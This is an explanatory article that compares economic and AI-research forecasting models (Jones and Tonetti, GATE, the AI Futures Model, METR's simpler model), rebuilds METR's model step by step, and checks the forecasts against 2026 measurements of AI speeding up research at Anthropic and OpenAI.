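s^(10/7) × $150,000

The estimated cost of an AI worker is about $15,000, based on computing prices in 2023 and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. At that cost, the economy would have to invest 20% of its output, a share that Western countries have reached before. The required share rises to 46% if an AI worker costs $50,000, and to 100% at $150,000. The estimate covers only computing and electricity, so AI workers that need a robot body would cost more.

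Growth could also be very fast for a limited time. If AI automated so much work that output rose tenfold and then levelled off, growth would average 33% a year if the rise took eight years, but only 8% if it took 30.

Erdil and Besiroglu criticise many objections for leaving out how much growth a given bottleneck would still allow. They give about even odds that widespread automation occurs and growth then exceeds 30% by the end of the century. Moll and Imas make no claim about the economy of 2080 or 2100, so this forecast conflicts with their view less than it seems to. Growth that first reached 30% in 2060 would fit both views.

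### Which tasks AI takes over, and when

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little specific to AI. Coey was responding to the January version, but the main objections also apply to the March version.

The model's most important simplification is that researchers can't choose which tasks to target. A single stock of ideas improves machines in the same proportion at every task. In practice, the tasks that hold back output become the most expensive, so inventors have the most to gain from automating them. If electricians were the last bottleneck, companies would put far more effort into robots that can wire a building. Tasks done by people would then be automated faster than the historical trend implies. The extra effort could still fail, since some tasks may be expensive because many inventors have already failed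 to automate them.

Coey also points out that the model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI research can't accelerate separately from other research in the model. Coey adds that AI might lower β or raise λ. Lowering β from 3 to 2 would multiply the feedback in the historical case by 1.5, raising it well above the threshold of 1.

Adding "digital workers" as a separate input, another of Coey's suggestions, would matter less by itself because Jones and Tonetti already let machines fully replace people within a task. Digital workers would change the forecast only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, or if their number could grow faster. Letting AI help people with the tasks they keep would be a more substantial change. If AI makes a nurse or negotiator more productive, it loosens the bottleneck even though the job isn't automated.

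Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the scarce input. Jones and Tonetti's equations support this, because if machines do every task, output grows with the number and quality of machines, whatever the value of σ. Data from a century in which people always did part of the work are therefore weak evidence about an economy in which they do none. But σ still determines how much output grows before full automation, and it can also be low for other scarce inputs, such as energy or land.

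The dispute is then mostly about when machines will be able to do the last essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs, such as running a kindergarten class or caring for a confused patient at night, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor, who expects general-purpose robots by about 2030, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. That forecast extends AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests to physical work, for which there is much less evidence. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

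Some tasks could stay human without limiting growth. Fortune (2026) reports on a paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, who suggests that much of today's work may not be essential for growth and may never be automated. If so, the rest of the economy could grow rapidly while people kept many jobs, and the share of jobs AI has taken over would be a poor guide to growth.

The forecasts depend on these assumptions:

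| Forecast | Source | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2.5% by 2075 | Jones and Tonetti | machines take over tasks at about the historical pace, and σ is 0.3 |
| Infinite income before 2060 | Jones and Tonetti | machines improve everywhere as they did in computing, and no essential task stays human |
| Growth above 10% very unlikely for 10–15 years | Moll and Imas | at least one of five necessary conditions fails |
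| Even odds of growth above 30% by 2100 | Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can replace most or all labour, and output can pay for more of it |
| Growth of at least 30% by 2040 | Bayesian Investor | general-purpose robots match typical workers by about 2030 |

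## Running the model forward and comparing published projections

Forecasters have to model the feedback and the bottlenecks together, because each changes the effect of the others. Few of these combined models have an exact solution, so forecasters simulate them in steps of a few days or weeks.

### From equations to a range of dates

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a starting date and set the constant δ so that growth in the first step equals measured growth. If software improves fivefold a year, it has to start at 1.61 log points a year.
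2. Give each uncertain parameter a range, and state which parameters tend to be high or low together.
3. Draw a value for every parameter, run the equations forward and record when the run reaches the milestone. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the median and the spread, including the runs that never reach the milestone.
5. Fix one parameter at the bottom of its range and then at the top, drawing the others as before. The parameter that moves the median most is the one most worth measuring.

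Tadepalli's 200,000 draws followed this pattern. The six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues and the two futures of Jones and Tonetti are each single runs, so their dates have no spread.

A model should also reproduce the recent past before anyone runs it forward. Many combinations of parameters match today's growth rate, but some imply that growth is speeding up and others that it is slowing down. Starting the model a few years back, with the staff and computing power that companies had then, rules out some of these combinations.

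### Four published projections

***GATE*** (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) models the whole world economy. It uses separate idea production functions for chips and software, with spending as research effort. (Its φ is the idea difficulty β, not 1−β.) Growth slows as either technology nears a physical ceiling, and building computing capacity faster costs disproportionately more. AI automates no new tasks until its training passes a threshold. After that, it automates a fixed share of tasks for every tenfold increase in effective computing power, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time.

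During automation, growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent 3% a year, according to the announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025).

**The AI Futures Model** (AI Futures Project, 2025), built by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, follows one leading AI company. It has a coding stage, which ends when AI can replace all the company's programmers, and then a stage for "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Research effort is taste multiplied by the output of experiments, which need both coding labour and computing power, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87 between the two. Software can accelerate through better taste alone if taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective computing power. This condition held in 38% of the runs that used the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers.

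**METR's model** simplifies this from 33 parameters to 8. Thomas Kwa described it in February 2026 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

***Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*** starts its calculation later, when AI already does as much research as people. Research effort across all fields then grows fivefold a year for a decade, which the paper calls its conservative case.

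| Projection | Inputs | Equation for progress | Bottlenecks included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | investment, chosen by the planner | semi-endogenous, with ceilings, for chips and for software | human tasks, cost of fast building, heat, land | most tasks automatable within 20 years, growth of 6–60% a year |
| AI Futures Project | staff, computing power, length of coding tasks AI can do | semi-endogenous, effort = taste × experiments | human coding, computing power for experiments | all coding automated by mid-2028 or mid-2030 (two makers' medians, early 2026) |
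| METR | staff, computing power | semi-endogenous, labour and computing power with σ = 1 | human tasks with σ = 0, computing power | 99% of AI research automated in late 2032 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | research effort growing fivefold a year | semi-endogenous, λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 | none in the equation | over 300 years of ordinary progress in ten |

The four results describe different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

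### Rebuilding METR's model

In METR's model, AI does a share f of the tasks, and the L researchers who do the rest set the pace. With staff L, computing power C and software efficiency S all equal to 1 in January 2026, the growth rate of software is

growth rate of S = 1.61 × [L(1−f₀)/(1−f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

where f₀ is the share automated at the start. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and to computing power. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve:

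f = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = x₀ + v ln(C × S)

Here x₀ is set so that f equals f₀ at the start, and v is the speed of automation. METR describes its values as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around:

| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5–4.2 | 2.85 |
| Share automated in January 2026, f₀ | 25–50% | 37.5% |
| Labour's share of returns, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12–0.35 | 0.235 |
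| Total returns, α+ζ | 0.8–1 | 0.9 |
| Idea difficulty, β | 0.3–1 | 0.65 |
| Starting pace of software | 5-fold a year | same |
| Staff | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | same |
| Computing power | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold, slowing from 2030 to 1.25-fold by 2058 | same |

With the midpoints, α is 0.21, ζ is 0.69 and x₀ is −0.51. After one year L is 2, C is 2.6 and S has reached 4.6. That puts x at 0.36, so AI does 59% of the tasks, and software is growing 1.46 log points a year, or 4.3-fold. Repeating this in small steps gives:

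| Start of | Tasks automated | Software efficiency | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 2027 | 59% | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 2029 | 89% | 83 | 16 |
| 2031 | 96.7% | 920 | 56 |
| 2033 | 98.9% | 6,800 | 180 |
| 2035 | 99.6% | 43,000 | 570 |

The last column shows research input before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find. The run passes 99% in early 2033, close to METR's median, which the note gives as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. The run's values for 2035 also fall within METR's ranges of 1,000- to 10-million-fold for efficiency and 300- to 3,000-fold for research.

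Automation contributes surprisingly little to the 180-fold rise in research by 2033. Growing computing power accounts for a factor of 46, automation for 2.4 and extra staff for 1.7.

### Which change moves the date most

Changing one quantity at a time and leaving the rest at their midpoints gives these dates for 99% automation:

| Change | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Slowness of automation, 1.5 or 4.2 | end of 2028 | spring 2038 |
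| Idea difficulty, 0.3 or 1 | early 2030 | mid-2035 |
| Share automated at the start, 50% or 25% | early 2032 | spring 2034 |
| Total returns, 1 or 0.8 | second half of 2032 | second half of 2033 |
| Starting pace, 5-fold or 3-fold a year | early 2033 | mid-2033 |

The slowness of automation matters more than any of METR's other parameters. At a value of 1.5, AI goes from doing half the tasks to doing 73% when effective computing power rises 4.5-fold, while at 4.2 the same increase takes a 67-fold rise. No experiment has measured this number. David Rein, whom Kwa consulted, prefers a range of 2.1 to 4.2, and using the midpoint of that range would delay the result by about a year.

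Labour's share of returns barely matters, because the labour available for each remaining task and computing power both grow quickly.

METR didn't vary the growth of computing power, which moves the date even more. If computing power grew only 0.3 log points a year from the start, the long-run rate under flat spending on chips, AI would automate 99% of tasks around 2042. Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 in any reasonable model unless progress stalls, for example because growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030.

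### When the start doesn't match the data

GATE sets its initial level of automation so that spending on computing matches the real economy, but its planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI. That is nearly $20 trillion a year, about 20 times actual AI capital spending in 2026. Epoch AI calls this prediction unrealistic. Unlike real investors, the planner knows in advance how well the investment will pay off, though an optional version of the model adds uncertainty about the payoff. In the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, two economists objected to another early result, world growth of 23% in 2027.

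The AI Futures Project corrected a subtler mismatch in its own model because it made the predicted dates too early. Until mid-2026, the model treated current progress as if people alone had produced it. If AI already speeds up research, this assumption counts the speed-up twice, once in the starting pace and again when the model adds automation.

Kwa doubts that METR's model can be tested on years before 2026, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Those years can still test the parts of the equation that don't involve automation. With METR's near-term growth in staff and computing power, and α and ζ at their midpoints, software growth would settle at 0.80/β log points a year without any automation. A β of 0.3 implies 15-fold growth a year, which nobody has observed. Much of the acceleration in runs with a low β comes from software growth rising toward the rate it would reach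 without automation.

### Parameters that move together

METR draws every parameter independently, although past growth links some of them. With METR's input growth, β must be 0.5 for software to improve at a steady fivefold a year. With the faster input growth that Ho and Whitfill measured, β must be 0.67. If software improves only threefold a year, those values rise to 0.73 and 0.98.

In the table above, lowering the starting pace to threefold delayed the result by less than half a year. If β changes with the starting pace, as it must to fit the data, the projected range shifts from late 2031 through early 2033 to early 2034 through late 2035. Sampling the two parameters independently hides this larger delay and also produces many runs whose simulated past doesn't match the historical data.

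The AI Futures Model links some parameters, such as how fast AI improves at coding and at research taste, which affects its forecast of what follows automated coding. In 17% of all runs, each doubling of research speed took less than 0.7 times as long as the one before. The share was about 35% among runs in which AI reached superhuman coding in 2027.

### Equations that settle the answer in advance

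Some equations build in the outcome they appear to predict. If AI's time horizon doubles in five months and each later doubling takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, regardless of what happens in laboratories. The AI Futures Project prefers this kind of curve because it expects AI eventually to beat people at tasks of any length. That expectation is a reason to think the curve will bend, but it doesn't determine when. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's makers, found that using a plain exponential instead, with the other settings unchanged, delayed automated coding by five years, to 2034. METR reports that changing the parameter for this curve can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

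METR's own model has the opposite bias. Once AI does most tasks, 1/(1−f) grows roughly in proportion to S^v, so software progress can accelerate with fixed chips and staff only if αv exceeds β. In METR's ranges, the highest αv is 0.23 and the lowest β is 0.3, so none of its runs can produce a software intelligence explosion, and the lack of one isn't evidence against it. Kwa deliberately made this conservative assumption.

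GATE assumes that enough computing power will automate every task. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, and models like this often show growth levelling off after full automation. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues say they left it out partly because including it can make output infinite, which their solution method can't handle.

The form of the equation also affects how many years of ordinary progress fit into a decade. With a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, effort that grows 4% a year produces the ordinary technology growth rate of 1.25% a year. If effort starts to grow fivefold a year, technology growth takes about three years to catch up and then settles near 0.5 log points a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports a 50-fold rise in technology after ten years. Solving the equation continuously gives a 33-fold rise, equal to about 280 years of ordinary progress.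 If AI's arrival also doubles total effort on the first day, the rise is 41-fold, or about 300 years of ordinary progress.

A footnote in the paper tries an equation in which growth rises only with the logarithm of effort, because extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments. The equation assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. Growth reaches 19.6% a year by the end of the decade, 13 times the ordinary 1.5%, but averages about 10.6%, which adds up to 70 years of progress instead of 300. The paper concedes that this makes the case for a century of progress in a decade less clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find. It still expects that much progress, partly because AI could design far better experiments and reuse old data.

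### More parameters than evidence

GATE has over forty parameters and the AI Futures Model 33. The makers of the latter say that data support only some of the values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Extra detail also gives errors more places to hide. In December 2025, the new model put superhuman coding about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, and most of that came from changes to the model:

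| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Harder ideas included, and less help from early AI | 2 years |
| Slower growth in staff and computing power | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included | 1 year |
| Updated parameters | 1 year |

The old model assumed, without its makers noticing, that software research never gets harder. It also had a programming error that exaggerated how much early AI would help.

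Lifland therefore adjusts the model's output by hand. In December, Lifland moved the median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. The adjusted forecast gave a 10% chance of automated coding by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2085. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI's time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed.

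### Criticisms and replies

Before building the simpler model, Kwa criticised the AI Futures Model in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Kwa objected to its reliance on the time horizon, arguing that nobody knows what it means for AI to complete a task that takes a person years. Kwa also said that a required horizon of 125 years was far more than automated coding needs. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too high and was already using a lower value. Another of the model's developers replied that the horizon is used only to set how much effective computing power automated coding requires, and that other measures could be used instead.

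By mid-2026 the forecasters had added two measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift, which they now trust most, is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo puts it at 2, expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thinks automated coding requires an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so automated coding would arrive in spring 2028.

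All three measures gave similar dates, which AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for each, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. METR's model isn't independent confirmation either, because Kwa based it on AI Futures Project's. The mid-2026 version accounts for the time needed to retrain models with new methods, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

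The two groups also disagree about how far computing power can substitute for labour. Kwa sets the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) at 1, so unlimited computing power would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. Lifland finds that implausible. Kwa answers that the ratio of computing power to labour changes only 10- to 100-fold over the forecast, too little for the assumption to matter much.

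The economist Ben Golub reviewed GATE for Epoch AI and recommended publication, but criticised its fixed value for how well AI substitutes for people. Golub expects that relationship to change, for example if AI systems that now do routine work for experts later supervise them, and thinks this could overturn some of the model's qualitative predictions. *GATE* lists the fixed value among its limitations. Golub also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, because companies that invest in AI ignore the benefits and dangers to everyone else. An optional version accounts for the benefits by letting investors undervalue research, but it leaves out the dangers.

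Epoch AI replies more broadly that GATE's results are conditional on the assumptions and aren't Epoch AI's own forecasts. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice, and advises users to change the settings slightly when a result looks odd. If the result then changes a lot, the program has probably made an error.

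## Checking a projection against what laboratories now measure

The published projections start in 2025 or 2026, so forecasters can already compare the first year or so of each projection with laboratories' measurements. Before AI helped much with research, growth in staff and computing power roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and software improved at a steady pace. If better AI is increasingly speeding up AI research, software should improve faster even if staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates.

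The speed-up also has to last, and progress will stay fast for a year only if AI's contribution keeps growing. Suppose software efficiency and research effort each triple every year, which makes r equal to 1, and better tools then triple the growth rate of software efficiency overnight. If λ is 1 and the tools get no better, half of the extra growth disappears within about three months because researchers reach the harder ideas sooner.

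### Why more code doesn't mean faster progress

The work AI does is the easiest thing for companies to count. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that lines of code merged per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's research staff get 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day they work themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Both figures measure inputs to research, and how much those inputs speed up progress depends on λ, β and the inputs that AI doesn't multiply.

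Suppose testing an idea takes a day of coding and a day of other work. If AI makes coding instant, researchers can test twice as many ideas, and code output doubles. An eightfold rise would have to include code that nobody bothered to write before, such as tests of less promising ideas. Kwa, who used Anthropic's figure to estimate how much AI speeds up its researchers, also notes that a strict bottleneck outside coding limits how far code output can rise.

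Hours saved are harder to measure, because estimates usually come from asking staff. Cunningham and colleagues list self-reported productivity gains of 1.4- to 2-fold in a METR survey of technical workers and about fourfold at Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Earlier METR research also showed that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

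The share of tasks that AI does has a different weakness because it leaves out the work between tasks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep doing this work, which is hard to specify but essential. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet release products only moderately faster. Narayanan also warns that researchers who all use similar models may come up with similar ideas. That would lower λ in the idea production function.

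### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has made the most direct measurement of the pace of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, contributing the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

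The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

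Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause the acceleration. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

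In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its estimate, it called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

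"Twice as fast" also assumes that every point on the index is an equal step. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. Cunningham and colleagues get around this problem by relating the index to the computing power used in training. Over a wide range, each tenfold increase in computing power has added about 15 points, so one point corresponds to about 17% more. This gives the index a usable unit as long as the relationship holds.

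### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI doubled the pace of capability progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.

Capability depends on both software and training computing power. If each produced half of the earlier progress and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three for this speed-up. Software research needs labour and experiments. If the two have equal weights and a σ of 1, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. If computing power for experiments has a weight of two thirds, as in earlier sections, labour would have to increase 8- to 27-fold.

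Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because ideas have become harder to find since the acceleration began. This increase may be too small. If r is 1 and the weights are equal, four months of software improving at three times its old pace would require another fourfold rise in labour. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, but METR distrusts self-reports of this kind.

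The measurement is also evidence of how well labour can replace experiments. If computing power for experiments stayed on trend and λ is 1, a σ of 0.45 caps the software speed-up at 1.4- to 1.8-fold. That cap is below METR's central estimate but still allows the bottom of its range.

METR's simpler forecasting model, rebuilt in the previous section, didn't predict any of this. With its parameters at their midpoints, software growth slows during 2026, from fivefold to 4.3-fold a year. Even with every parameter at the fast end of its range, the growth rate doesn't double until the end of 2026. The model may assume that research is automated more slowly than it really is, or its starting pace may already include part of the acceleration. Anthropic may also be ahead of the other companies.

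### Time horizons and delegated research

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. The method is broadly the same as in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). With the new rate, Tadepalli's capability returns rise from 3.45 to about 4.1, but the forecast barely changes because efficiency is still the limit.

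*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which uses data from OpenAI's own research, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

These figures offer some evidence on the speed of automation, the parameter that moved METR's forecast most. In that model, the odds that AI can do a task grow at a steady rate if effective computing power does. At OpenAI, the odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, about twice as fast as in the midpoint run. Either automation is faster or effective computing power grew faster than in that run. But success on tasks of one length doesn't measure the share of all research that AI can do, and staff may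 give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. If AI did only that 26%, research labour could rise to at most 1.35 times its old level if σ is 0, or 1.8 times if σ is 0.5. Cotra's four- to ninefold increase therefore requires AI to help a great deal with the work that people still lead.

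| Measurement | Term it informs | Who rated it | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace, about 2 times as fast | growth of capability, and through it of A | METR, using Anthropic's index | most of the strongest evidence, including the reasons for crediting AI |
| Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | how fast the human share of tasks shrinks | METR, mostly with automatic scoring | the horizons of unreleased models |
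| OpenAI's agents, 46% of two- to four-hour tasks | share of tasks automated, and its speed | OpenAI | the internal tasks |
| Anthropic's research, 26% led by Claude | share of tasks automated | Anthropic's models | the work records behind the ratings |

### From measurements to the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine such measurements into a single test. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

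returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software

The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers. Cunningham and colleagues set the first, the returns to research (r), to 1 because software efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year. The second is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the capability index. They take the third, 6.5, from the relationship between that index and computing power. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point must raise research effort by at least 15%. Reported speed-ups among engineers suggest an increase of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, although the 9% appears to be rising.

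A change in one input can reverse the result. If software improves tenfold a year, the paper's highest listed estimate, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the paper's estimate of 9%. If research effort grows fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to 22%. Faster growth is possible, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as a very loose first draft and the effect of capability on software progress as its most uncertain link.

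### Naam's case against an explosion

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* but is more sceptical. He estimates the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2. He argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks, that returns diminish sharply, and that developers may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. In September, he also saw no sign of acceleration.

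METR's assessment is the main answer to that last point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once and was otherwise unchanged, but Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that view.

Even a loop too weak to sustain itself can speed up progress. Suppose software would triple each year without AI's help and training computing power grows 4.5-fold a year. With an r of 1, a loop strength of 0.6 eventually makes capability grow about 2.4 times as fast as it would without the loop. Naam's 0.1 to 0.2 makes it grow only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's central estimate therefore fits the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues better than Naam's does, but neither loop leads to an explosion unless it gets stronger.

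Naam's objection to benchmarks has more support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations that convert capability scores into time horizons give task lengths, at 80% success, that are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply.

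Critics reply that the capability index may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. The last objection matters more for an 80% success threshold than for a 50% one. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam also criticises Anthropic for withholding the evidence that could settle the dispute.

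### What a doubling reveals about λ and r

Suppose software progress doubles from 1.1 to 2.2 log points a year while effective research input, including the work of AI, also doubles. If the technology level has barely changed, then 2^λ = 2, so λ = 1.

If the comparison covers a longer period, ideas have also become harder to find:

ln 2 = λ ln 2 − β × (rise in ln A)

If software efficiency tripled in the meantime and β is 0.5, λ has to be 1.8. An analyst who ignored that ideas get harder to find would still estimate λ at 1.

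Neither result determines r, because r also depends on β. With a λ of 1, the same doubling is compatible with all of these cases:

| β | r | Growth rate after A doubles again at constant effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 71% of its previous level |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% |

Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort doesn't give r during an acceleration because, as Cunningham and colleagues show, the ratio equals r only on a balanced growth path. Doubling effort is also different from doubling its growth rate.

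### Figures that laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could feasibly share. The first three figures below are based on their list, and the others would address the gaps in the 2026 measurements:

- The computing power needed to reach a fixed score, each quarter and at several training scales. This would show how fast A grows.
- Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI for research, with the growth of each. Almost no public data exist on the last.
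- The share of adopted software improvements that came from AI, and how much computing power each one saved.
- Scores of unreleased models, dated by when training finished.
- Success rates on a fixed set of real research tasks, rerun with every new model and checked by people outside the company.
- The pace of software progress during periods when research input stayed roughly constant, which would help to estimate β.
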